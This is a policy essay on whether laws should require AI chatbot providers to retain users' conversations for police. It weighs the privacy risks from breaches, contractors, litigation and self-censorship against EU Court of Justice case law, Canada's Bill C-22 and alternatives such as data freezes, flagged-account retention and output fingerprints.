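Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, then used a language model to classify the 1.24 million messages. The model detected personal information in 34.5% of them, most often about work and education, daily habits, or mood and personality. Using the same pool of donations, Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations. About 3.6% carried a high privacy risk because, for example, they combined a stigmatised illness with a named hospital. People who donate their history probably have less to hide than those who refuse, so the true figures may be higher.

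Chats reveal more than searches about some things and less about others. Zaman and Garimella also had 212 Indian participants donate their Google and YouTube histories, and asked a model to guess facts about each person from each source. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income, though the differences were mostly small. Chats stand out more for the reasons and plans they contain, which police also want, than for the facts they disclose.

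Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Still, nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances.

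### Lesser offences

Collecting everybody's records is expensive, but looking something up in them is cheap, so agencies that weren't part of the original case for the store ask for access too. Since 2015, Australia has required phone and internet companies to keep metadata for two years, with access limited to about twenty agencies. The industry group Communications Alliance later listed dozens of other bodies, including local councils, that had requested data through an older law. In 2020, a parliamentary committee recommended closing that route.

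The same could happen with AI chats, although the numbers are still small. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. The total does not show how serious the crimes were.

A legislature can also lower the legal standard for access at the same time as it creates the store. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group that opposes Bill C-22, points out that the bill would allow metadata retention and lower the standard for obtaining subscriber information from reasonable grounds to believe to reasonable grounds to suspect. Hannaford expects the bill's broad definition of a service provider to cover AI companies. Obtaining the chats themselves would still require a stricter order.

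### Governments that punish speech

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a website in New York notes on the government's instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data that tied the account to his office, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Metadata was enough for this, but a stored chat could also have given the authorities his draft.

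Exiles are harder to reach through the courts, but a government can recruit someone inside the company that holds their data. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. They accused one, an engineer, of looking up the details of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including some belonging to critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted the other employee in 2022, but the engineer had already left for Saudi Arabia.

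These cases come from email and social media, and they may understate the danger from chatbots. A journalist who pastes interview notes into a chatbot for translation may leave a source's name in the provider's records, and an exile who asks for help with a letter home may leave a relative's address there. In one ChatGPT conversation that became public through the service's sharing feature, a user asked for help writing criticism of the Egyptian government. The user could be imprisoned for this if they live in Egypt.

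A repressive government can also request a critic's chats through the ordinary legal route by describing the critic as a fraudster. A US judge may recognize the deception, but has no say if the company also stores the chats in the critic's own country.

### Breaches

In October 2026, Cybernews researchers found that 302.ai, an AI platform, had exposed 17.6 million files in online storage. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that these included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that business documents were exposed too. Nobody confirmed that criminals had taken anything, which was also true of many earlier exposures.

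In November 2026, the security firm Dragos published a test of whether AI providers leak the prompts they receive. Over five months, the security researcher HD Moore and colleagues sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account (Faisal, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, 2026). Each secret went to only one provider, so if anyone tried to use it, the team knew which company had leaked it. Attackers used secrets from three providers, in some cases when the team had switched on zero data retention (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026).

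Users type secrets into their chats. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, about 8,000 messages contained account credentials, which a thief can use the same day. Other chats can be used for blackmail.

Many conversations have also become public without a break-in, because users pressed a share button without realising how many people could find the link. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* mentions confidential contracts and chats in which people tried to make sense of their relationships. A retention law would neither cause nor prevent this kind of leak.

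### Contractors

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors do not see usernames, and software removes personal information first, though OpenAI acknowledges that the software can miss some. The contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows roughly where the person lives.

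Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of those memories without the user asking, and that 41% contained health information. One example, with the details changed, describes a 52-year-old farmer in treatment for severe depression. A contractor from the same district who read a summary like that could probably identify the person, even with the username removed.

In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company pointed to a help page only after the story appeared.

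Some companies have contractors read chats to check the quality of replies. That does not require a year of old chats, so a retention law would not create the practice. But if the law did not restrict what else companies could do with chats they had to keep for the police, contractors could end up reading those as well.

### Lawsuits and divorces

In 2023 a teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In an October 2024 chat, R.K.C., then 14, asked what his father had meant by saying that he would get a million-dollar settlement and that if that didn't make him happy, nothing would. A defence lawyer could use that question to suggest that the family cared mainly about money. One of R.K.C.'s lawyers said the logs had "no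 bearing" on how the case ended (Waldvogel and De Vynck, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

Employers have also sought chat records. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a discrimination case, and the defendants asked the court for all her AI logs, according to NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) explains that the judge refused because the law protects material a party prepares for a lawsuit. That protection would not cover a husband's complaints about his marriage. justnice's *Your AI Chats Can Be Used Against You* (2026) mentions several divorce and custody cases that used chat histories, but the site is anonymous and a weak source.

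Lawyers usually demand chats from the other party, who can hand over only what still exists. A retention law would create a second copy at the provider, even of chats the user had deleted. Such demands can also grow, as in the *New York Times* case, where the number of conversations demanded rose from 20 million to more than 100 million within three months, according to Christakis.

### Self-censorship

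People may stop asking some questions if they think the police might read them. EFF predicts this will happen with chatbots but gives no figures. The best measurements come from older services.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on US internet surveillance. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after that month. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) used Google data on selected search terms in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. It found a drop of a few percent in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

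Both studies measured the reaction to a scandal about secret spying, and a retention law debated publicly in parliament might cause less alarm. A 2008 survey by the German polling company Forsa asked directly about retention soon after Germany's first retention law took effect. Of about a thousand people, 11% said they had already avoided using the phone or email at least once because of the law. About half said they would not use them to contact a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor. Opponents of the law commissioned the survey, and people do not always act as they tell pollsters they would.

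People may be avoiding sensitive questions even though ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to about 900 million in February 2026, soon after a court order had shown that deleted chats could be kept. Someone who stops asking about depression but still asks for recipes counts as a user. If health conversations made up 21% of the total, as in the donated histories, and fell by a fifth, the total would fall by only about 4%. A company could easily miss that drop, although it might seriously affect people who needed the advice.

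Self-censorship would also make chats less useful to the police. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted by ABC 17 News calls chats a "treasure trove" because suspects believe the chats are confidential and ask very direct questions. A well-publicised retention law would weaken that belief.

### Innocent people in a reverse search

A reverse search can put innocent people on a police list even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a provider receives 100 million prompts a day and erases each one when the retention period ends. The Porto police learn of the fraud on day 35 and ask the provider which users requested a firmer letter from a supplier. The search wrongly returns one in every ten million prompts, each from a different person. These numbers are illustrative.

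| Retention period | Prompts stored | Innocent users returned | Is the fraudster on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 billion | 300 | No |
| 180 days | 18 billion | 1,800 | Yes |
| 365 days | 36.5 billion | 3,650 | Yes |

With 30 days of storage, the police get the records of 300 innocent people but not the fraudster's. With longer storage they also get the fraudster's, but the number of innocent people rises in proportion, to 1,800 at 180 days and 3,650 at 365 days.

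The police could avoid most of this by limiting the dates. They know when the email arrived, so they could search only the week before it. That search would cover 700 million prompts and return about 70 innocent people, and keeping records for longer than needed to include that week would not change those numbers. Longer storage therefore does the most harm when police do not know the date, or when nobody makes them specify it.

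The wording of the search matters even more. If the police asked software to find every prompt that seemed to involve imitating a supplier, instead of searching for the email's text, the error rate might be one in 100,000, and even the one-week search would return 7,000 people.

A single search poses a tiny risk to any one person. The median participant in Zaman and Hoque's study had written 427 prompts. If all of them were in the store and a search of it falsely matched one prompt in ten million, that person would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being wrongly listed. After a thousand such searches, the chance of being wrongly listed at least once would be about 4%.

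### How far safeguards help

Supporters of retention reply that the harm comes from misuse, which the law can control. Police would need a judge's approval, a log would record everyone who opened a file, and anyone who misused the records would face penalties.

Judicial approval works best against overuse by the police. A judge can refuse a request about a broken windscreen, or limit a reverse search to one week and a distinctive text. This protection depends on a statute that lists the crimes serious enough to justify access, and a later parliament can lengthen the list. It also depends on the judge being independent, so it offers the least protection to people whose own government wants to silence them.

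Logs and penalties should deter curious employees and contractors, but they are weaker against someone working for a foreign state. The Twitter engineer's alleged lookups went on for about six months, and the engineer was beyond prosecutors' reach by the time they brought charges.

Rules on police access don't stop divorce lawyers from demanding stored chats. A legislature could bar chats that companies are required to keep from being used in civil cases. This would remove most of the added risk, though lawyers could still demand whatever remained in a user's own account.

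Safeguards reduce self-censorship only if people trust them. When Forsa did its survey, German police already generally needed a judge's order to get retained phone data, but about half of those questioned still said they would avoid using the phone for confidential conversations.

A thief who breaks into the store bypasses the need for a court order and may leave no trace in the log. Fines give companies a reason to protect the data, but cannot recover it once somebody has copied it. The size of the loss depends on how much the company stored. If a provider had to keep deleted chats for a year instead of 30 days, a thief who copied everything would get about twelve times as many of the conversations that users had tried to erase.

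## What may the law require providers to keep?

Storing less data is the surest way to limit what a thief can copy, and EU law already pushes companies to do so. A legislature that wants providers to keep more has to make an exception, and the EU's Court of Justice has been ruling for over a decade on how broad that exception may be.

### Why a provider in the EU needs a law to keep more

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so the company chooses the period, tells users what it is or how it decides, and must be able to justify it to a regulator. OpenAI's 30-day period for deleted chats is based on this kind of reasoning about safety and legal needs, as are the open-ended periods for account metadata.

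A company can usually keep personal data only for a purpose of its own. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, justify processing personal data by its interest in helping the police detect crime, because that interest is unrelated to its business. An AI provider may keep a flagged chat so that its safety team can investigate, but it could not keep everyone's deleted chats for a year in case the police asked for them.

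A retention law could give a provider a legal basis for keeping chats, since the GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation. The obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law, serve a public interest and be proportionate. An obligation that meets those conditions also overrides a user's request for erasure. An Indian or American retention law does not qualify, so OpenAI's Irish company could not rely on one to keep the chats of a user in Lyon.

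A law requiring providers to keep the text of chats would need a further justification. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on health, religion, sexuality or political opinions, and a store of everyone's prompts would hold a very large amount of such data, since users often discuss their health with chatbots. The exception that best fits a retention law requires a substantial public interest and specific safeguards.

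### The Court's rulings from 2014 to 2024

The Court first dealt with retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), where it struck down the EU directive on telephone and internet data. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But according to the Council of the European Union's summary of the case, the directive covered every person and all traffic data, without any distinction based on that aim.

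The ruling left open whether member states could keep similar laws. The Swedish phone company Tele2 decided that they could not, and told its regulator the next day that it would stop storing the data. The police complained, the regulator ordered Tele2 to resume, and the dispute reached the EU Court of Justice together with a British case. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that a state may not make companies keep everybody's traffic and location data to fight crime. A state may require targeted retention for serious crime, which means choosing in advance which data to keep, for example by person, place or period. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent body before they see the data, and companies must store it inside the EU.

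Governments objected that police seldom know in advance who will commit a crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court replaced its single prohibition with rules that allow more intrusive retention for more serious threats. A state that faces a genuine and serious threat to national security may order general retention of traffic and location data for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it may require targeted retention, quick freeze, or general retention of users' IP addresses. It may require companies to keep users' names and addresses to investigate any crime.

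Two judgments in 2022 ruled out possible ways around the scale. In one, an Irish case brought by a convicted murderer, the Court held that police cannot use data stored for national security to investigate a murder, because even serious crime ranks below national security. In the other, Germany argued that its law was mild because it kept location data for only four weeks and most other data for ten, but the Court still treated it as general retention. A government therefore could not make general retention of chat metadata lawful just by limiting it to 30 days.

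The Court became more permissive about IP addresses in its second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024), which concerned a French authority that pursues illegal downloads. It had previously treated the general retention of IP addresses as a serious intrusion, because someone could combine them with other data to reconstruct a person's online life. In 2024 it allowed states to require retention even for ordinary offences, provided that companies keep IP addresses strictly apart from other categories of data and police use them only to identify a suspect. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, lawyers disagree about whether the Court changed direction or made an exception for one scheme.

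| Data | Purpose | Whose data a law may require companies to keep | Closest match in an AI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Any crime | Everybody's | The account holder's name, email and payment details |
| IP addresses of users' connections | Serious crime | Everybody's, for a limited time | The addresses used to log in |
| IP addresses of users' connections | Any crime | Everybody's, if companies keep them strictly separate | The same addresses |
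| Traffic and location data | National security | Everybody's, for a limited time, during a serious threat | Times of use, and the websites an agent contacted |
| Traffic and location data | Serious crime | Only selected people's, places' or periods', or whatever a quick freeze saves | The same data |
| Traffic and location data | Other crime | Nobody's | The same data |
| Content | Any | The Court has approved no general retention | Prompts and outputs |

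Member states have applied the scale unevenly. French authorities have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, which lets them routinely order general retention, and France's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted this. Italy can keep traffic data for six years in organised crime and terrorism cases, although its data protection authority considers that disproportionate. Austria and Slovenia have no retention duty. Portugal requires companies to keep basic identity data and IP addresses for a year, but traffic and location data only with a judge's approval. If the Porto fraudster had been in Lisbon, a Portuguese internet company could still have named the customer behind the connection long after the police learned of the crime.

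The limits on retention may soon change again. The Belgian Constitutional Court has asked the Court of Justice about Belgium's 2022 law, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on 3 September 2026. He would extend the 2024 reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). General retention could then be lawful if companies stored each category separately and nobody could combine them at any point in the retention period. He still thought that several of the Belgian rules broke EU law, partly because they did not require this separation and let companies extend the retention period themselves.

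### Would the rulings reach a chatbot?

Most of these cases interpret the e-Privacy Directive, which protects data held by communications services. A chatbot probably isn't a communications service, because the EU's telecommunications code defines an interpersonal communications service as one that lets people exchange information directly with each other. A group chat in which people write to each other as well as to the chatbot comes closer to meeting that definition, unless the feature is only a minor addition to the service.

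The Court's limits would apply even if chatbots do not count as communications services. The French rules in the 2020 case also covered hosting companies, which store material for their customers and do not count as communications services either. The Court examined that part of the law under the GDPR instead, read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and held that a state may not require hosting companies to retain everybody's personal data without distinction. Chatbot providers are in much the same position. A retention law for account names and login addresses would have a good chance of surviving, because the Court has approved general retention of those categories elsewhere. A law that made providers record everybody's times of use, or every website their agents contacted, would face the same objections that led the Court to reject the telephone laws.

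It is harder to say whether the law may require providers to keep prompts and outputs. In 2014 the Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. Under the Charter, a state may limit a right in proportion to a good reason, but may never take away its essence. A year later, in the first *Schrems* case, about transfers of Facebook data to the United States, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications does take away the essence of the right to privacy. If the same applied to a store of chats, a government could not defend the law by pointing to the crimes it solved, because a court would not weigh that benefit against the harm to privacy.

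Supporters of retention could reply that storing chats is different from giving authorities access to them. The *Schrems* ruling concerned authorities with general access to content, whereas under a retention law the provider would hold the chats and police would need an order for each account. Supporters could also point out that an AI provider is a party to the conversation, while a phone company only carries its customers' calls. EU law already requires some companies to keep what their customers told them. Investment firms, for example, must record telephone calls about client orders and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if a regulator asks.

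Both replies have some merit, but the existing duties, such as those on investment firms, are narrow. A customer placing an order for shares knows that the call is about a transaction and that the firm is recording it, whereas someone may ask a chatbot about a lump, a debt and a marriage in one evening. The Advocate General's solution of storing categories of data separately would not help either, since it relies on each category revealing little by itself, and one long chat can reveal a great deal. A general duty to keep everybody's prompts would therefore probably fail in the Court of Justice, though no case has tested it. A duty limited to accounts with a demonstrable link to serious crime would be more likely to survive.

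In the Porto case, a general duty within these limits would have preserved the account metadata, but probably not the false email or the tool log that the police need to find the account.

### The EU's plan for a new law

The law that most member states described to the Danish presidency in 2025 would also leave out content, but it would make companies store metadata for about a year. The Council of the European Union says that several of the fifteen governments that replied in writing want the law to cover at least the same services as the e-Evidence Regulation. Such a law would apply to ChatGPT and Claude if courts accept that storage is a defining part of those services. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator also wants the rules to be technology-neutral, which would make it easier to include AI providers without naming them. But police would gain almost nothing except account metadata,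 which AI companies already tend to keep for long periods.

Governments also want more freedom than the Court has given them. Most consider targeted retention inadequate. They argue that phone networks cannot limit storage to an area, that choosing people with criminal records misses first offenders, and that victims in a remote village would get less protection than those in a city. Several would prefer to vary storage by type of data and period, with strict rules on access. That would suit investigators, but the Court has insisted that strict access rules cannot make overly broad retention lawful, so a law on this model could come before the Court again.

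The European Data Protection Board supports common EU rules but warned that a retention duty on every present and future company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. It also rejected the argument, since made by the Advocate General, that the 2024 IP address ruling justifies keeping more revealing data. Telecommunications companies want compensation for the cost. Microsoft proposed limiting the duty to basic subscriber and traffic data that companies already hold, with possible exemptions for business services. Applied to AI, Microsoft's limit would not affect zero-retention contracts, because providers would not have to start collecting anything.

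The European Commission suggested that it might propose a law by the end of June 2026 if its consultation supported one. In July, with the Commission's assessment still unpublished, González Vidal and Mildebrath wrote in *Towards new EU data retention rules* that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state, which they don't name, had reservations. Opponents can also point to the thin evidence that retention solves crimes. No proposal seems to have followed by early December.

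Changes to the GDPR itself are further along. In October the member states agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still agree the final text with the European Parliament, and the current GDPR applies until they do.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's parliament is much closer to creating a retention duty. Part 2 of Bill C-22 would let the cabinet make regulations requiring "core providers" to keep categories of metadata for up to six months. The government's first version, in March 2026, set the limit at a year, and the House of Commons passed the six-month limit on 18 June.

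Bill C-22 does not list the categories of metadata that providers may have to keep, but it mentions one, transmission data, which covers details such as the time, origin, destination and size of a communication. Regulations could not require a company to keep information that would reveal the content of what users sent, their web browsing history or their social media activities. The House added a condition that each category must be essential for effective and timely investigations. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part 2* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) calls this requirement vague because the bill does not explain what makes metadata essential.

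Under Bill C-22, the Canadian cabinet could designate AI providers by adding them to the list of core providers, which is empty in the bill. The bill defines an electronic service as one that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information in digital form, and the company need only serve people in Canada. A chatbot easily fits this definition, which *The Deeply Problematic Part 2 of Bill C-22* (2026) points out would include a law firm that sends emails. Officials have told the Canadian lawyer who wrote it that they intend to cover phone and internet companies, cloud computing, social media and online games. They did not include AI companies in those examples, although they mentioned OpenAI when they discussed the bill's rules on requests to foreign companies.

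The minister of public safety could also impose the same duties on any electronic service provider, without relying on the list, through an order lasting up to two years. The company would first have a chance to respond, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews security decisions, would have to approve the order. Public Safety Canada (2026) says the minister might use this power, for example, when the regulations don't cover a new technology. The company could not disclose the order without permission, so users might never learn that their chatbot was keeping records for the government. A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to C$250,000 a day.

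An AI provider under either power would have to keep login times, IP addresses and perhaps device details, but not prompts or outputs. The exclusion covers anything that "would reveal" content, so it should also cover a flag such as "possible impersonation", and probably a tool log showing which websites an agent opened. The minister's office described the duty to Global News as "strictly for metadata".

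The clause's effect on the Montreal internet company could matter more to the Porto police, because that company knows who had the IP address on the day of the fraud. If the Californian provider handed over the address within weeks, the internet company could probably still name the customer under a six-month rule. If the police had to wait ten months for an American warrant, the internet company would by then no longer have to keep the record, unless Canadian police had already frozen it.

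The main dispute in the Senate was whether companies would have to collect metadata that they do not collect now. Richard Burchill, an RCMP assistant commissioner, told senators that metadata passes through every such company's systems, and that a company saying collection did not fit its business model "becomes problematic" (Geist, *Doubling Down on Metadata*, 2026). Senator Colin Deacon proposed limiting the duty to metadata that companies already collect, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 38 votes to 32 on 2 December (Geist, *The Bill C-22 Metadata Debate*, 2026). The bill's sponsor had argued that police also want signals between phones and cell towers, which companies do not need for their business. Under the same reading, an AI company could have to log the connections of people who use its chatbot without an account.

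The Senate passed the bill 58 to 6, with three abstentions, on 3 December and sent it back to the House of Commons with amendments (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The most important amendment for retention would allow a duty only if the cabinet, or the minister in the case of an order, was satisfied that the duty was necessary and proportionate. Police witnesses had opposed that test.

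A day later the government gave notice that it would ask the House to keep the test for ministerial orders and drop it for regulations. According to Geist's *Removing the Guardrails* (2026), the government argues that the Senate's wording would force the cabinet to analyse each obligation separately instead of weighing them together, and that the cabinet already has to consider necessity and proportionality when it makes regulations. The government could meet the first objection, which concerns drafting, by using the wording it accepts for orders. The second is weaker, because a condition in the statute would give a court firmer grounds for striking down a regulation than the cabinet's own policy on writing regulations. An official had also reassured senators during the debate on metadata that the test would guide the regulations.

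If the House agrees with the government, the Senate can accept the change or insist on its amendment. Whatever the two chambers decide about the amendment, companies would not have to start keeping metadata at once, because the regulations may take years, according to Geist's *Years of Uncertainty* (2026). The duty would probably also face a constitutional challenge. Lyn and colleagues argue that it turns companies into agents of the state and makes the storage itself a warrantless seizure, contrary to section 8 of the Canadian Charter. The government can answer that the retention clause authorizes nobody to read the data, which would still require a separate legal power. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2024 that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, so a court would probably treat the stored data as private. The Supreme Court has not decided whether forcing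 a company to store data counts as a seizure.

### Log rules that already exist

Some existing laws require companies to keep logs, though their drafters had safety, hacking or state control of the internet in mind.

| Rule | Minimum period | What it could preserve of a chat | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Six months | When the system ran, faults and other events | Ordinary chatbot use |
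| China's Cybersecurity Law | Six months | Connections, logins and system events | Usually the text |
| China's generative AI rules | None stated | Records of users whom the provider finds breaking the law | Everyone else's chats |
| India's computer security directions | 180 days | Connections, IP addresses and system events | Usually the text |
| India's data protection rules | One year | Possibly the whole chat, with its metadata | Data that cannot identify anyone |

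The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and certain police work. The company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

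The logs are meant for tracing faults and monitoring risks, so the Act requires little about what a user typed. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, where the log must include the image or other input that produced a match and identify the people who checked the match. A general chatbot that helps with letters is not a high-risk system, so the Act would not have required a log of the Porto conversation, even after 2027. An employer who set up the same chatbot to rank job applicants could become responsible for the logs, because the Act treats anyone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its provider.

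China's Cybersecurity Law makes network operators keep relevant network logs for at least six months, but does not require them to store the content of messages. Under the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds somebody using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. The same rules forbid providers from unlawfully retaining prompts and usage records that identify a user. On paper this resembles the middle position in the retention debate, which ties storage to flagged accounts, though Chinese law counts some political speech as illegal. Providers must also verify their users' identities, so a login record in China is much better evidence of who was typing than a throwaway email address is in California.

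Since 2022, India's computer security agency, CERT-In, has required companies to keep their system logs for a rolling 180 days. The directions were written with cyberattacks in mind, and typical examples are firewall and server logs. These logs would show that an account connected from a certain address, but would include a prompt only if the company's software logged it. The directions also require companies that rent out servers to keep their customers' names, contact details and IP addresses for five years after the contract ends. This is one of the few rules that could help police find someone who avoided AI companies by running a model on a rented server.

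From May 2027, India's data protection rules of November 2025 are due to require companies to keep personal data, the associated traffic data and other logs for at least a year after processing them, so that the state can use them for purposes that include national security and carrying out other laws. Companies must then erase the data unless another law requires longer storage. The rules do not mention chatbots or exclude content, and a prompt linked to a named account is personal data. Read literally, they would make OpenAI or Google keep an Indian user's chats for a year even if the user deleted them. The government could read the duty more narrowly, as covering only the records needed to show how a company handled someone's data.

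## Can records serve investigators without exposing everyone?

Lawmakers, campaigners and engineers have proposed alternatives to keeping readable chats for a year, as India's rules may require. These designs would store less data, or store it so that no single company or agency could open it. Some of them would have helped the Porto police, who had the text of the false email but no account name.

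### Freezing instead of storing

If the law relied on preservation alone, providers would keep deleting chats on their own schedules, except in accounts that police told them to preserve. This works when a victim reports a threat within days, or when officers arrest a suspect whose chats are still in the account. It also adds almost nothing to the data a thief could copy.

Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that civil society groups and academics challenge retention itself because investigators can use freezes instead. EU law allows a serious intrusion on privacy only if a milder measure would not be enough, and a freeze affects only people whom the police already have a reason to investigate. Austria and Slovenia have no retention duty and rely on freezes and on whatever companies keep for business. An Austrian freeze can last a year, long enough for a ten-month treaty request, but a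 Slovenian one lasts at most 60 days.

Member states answer that freezing records preserves only what a company already has. Companies differ in what they store and for how long, and national freezing powers differ too. Some police forces want records kept longer, particularly for investigating fraud, cybercrime and child abuse material, because they often discover these crimes late.

This objection is weaker for chatbots than for telephones. A phone company has little reason to keep a list of calls once the customer has paid the bill, whereas ChatGPT and Claude keep saved chats until the user deletes them. But a late freeze cannot recover deleted or temporary chats, and an offender who expects to be investigated is more likely than other users to have deleted some.

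A freeze also protects privacy only if companies are not already keeping a large store of data. In France, police can apparently freeze data that companies stored for national security and then use it to investigate serious crime, although the EU's Court of Justice has ruled out that kind of reuse.

Mildebrath and González Vidal mention another alternative, the login trap. Police ask a provider to record the IP address the next time a suspect logs in, and the internet company identifies the customer using that address soon after the connection. The trap stores nothing about anyone else and doesn't depend on old records. It would have worked in the Porto case if the police had known the account and the fraudster had kept using it.

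### Longer storage for flagged accounts

Tiered retention means deleting most chats quickly and keeping those that a classifier or an employee has marked as suspicious. Anthropic already does this by choice and keeps flagged text for up to two years. The design suits crimes that look alarming at the time, such as threats and bomb-making. It protects everyone else less if the flags are often wrong.

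Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them concern a serious crime. The provider can set its classifier to flag more or fewer conversations. The error rates here are invented.

| Setting | Criminal conversations kept each day | Criminal conversations missed | Innocent conversations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches half, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
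| Loose: catches nine in ten, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100,000 |

The loose classifier correctly leaves 99.9% of innocent conversations unflagged, yet more than 99% of those it flags are innocent, because the crimes are so rare. Judging an alert by the classifier's accuracy while ignoring that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. Employees could clear the wrong flags, but at two minutes per flag, the loose setting would require about 420 people reading full time.

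Even the loose setting keeps only a thousandth of all conversations, so a thief would get far less than from general retention. But the wrongly flagged conversations would come from crime novelists, security researchers, people describing abuse they had suffered and people in despair, and would be among the most damaging to leak. A provider can limit the harm by keeping only the flagged conversation, not the whole account.

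*Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026) argues that software for detecting child abuse images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is not reliable enough to scan private communications. By 1 December 2026, 594 experts from 34 countries had signed this open letter. They want detection only for suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. The letter is about messages between people, but flagging AI chats poses much the same problem, since in both cases software has to infer a person's intentions from a conversation.

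A law that required providers to flag chats would also raise a legal problem in the EU. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed states to order automated analysis of everybody's traffic and location data only for national security, for a limited time, and with a person checking each positive result. Scanning what people typed is more intrusive than analysing traffic and location data. A provider that scans for its own safety reasons is in a different position because no state has ordered the scanning.

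The missed conversations matter as much as the false alarms, and even a correct flag may not save a chat from deletion. If the law let providers keep a flagged chat only after an employee had confirmed the suspicion, the provider would have deleted the Porto chat with the rest, because nobody looked at its flag.

### Metadata without the conversation

Most EU governments and the Canadian parliament favour keeping metadata but not content. Metadata helps once police have identified an account, because it can link a suspect's phone to a login or clear an owner whose account was stolen. A thief who copied it would learn who used the service and when, but not what they asked.

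The police lose the text that connects an account to a crime, which they needed in the Porto case. Both sides also lose the prompts that show what the user meant.

A more intrusive kind of metadata would have solved the case. The registrar knows to the second when it sold the false web address. If the provider had logged which websites each user's agent contacted, and when, it could have matched that time to an account without reading any prompts. But the log would also show whose agent had booked an appointment at which clinic.

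Metadata may not identify a user if they include only an IP address, because internet companies often put many customers behind one address and tell them apart by port number. Europol and Eurojust therefore want companies to keep both, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal, but EDRi warns that this could seriously intrude on privacy. The port number helps only if the AI provider recorded it at login, since the internet company needs both numbers to find the right customer.

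### Fingerprints of what the system wrote

The Porto police had the email and needed to know which account it came from. A provider could tell them without keeping readable chats if it stored a fingerprint of each output, which is a short code computed from the text.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole output, but changing one comma produces a different hash. A more robust method, familiar from plagiarism checkers, is to hash every run of eight consecutive words. Suppose the false email has 120 words, which makes 113 runs. If the fraudster changed five words, each change would alter at most eight runs, so at least 73 would still match. The provider should mix a secret key into each hash. Otherwise, a thief who stole the fingerprints could guess at texts, hash them and see which matched.

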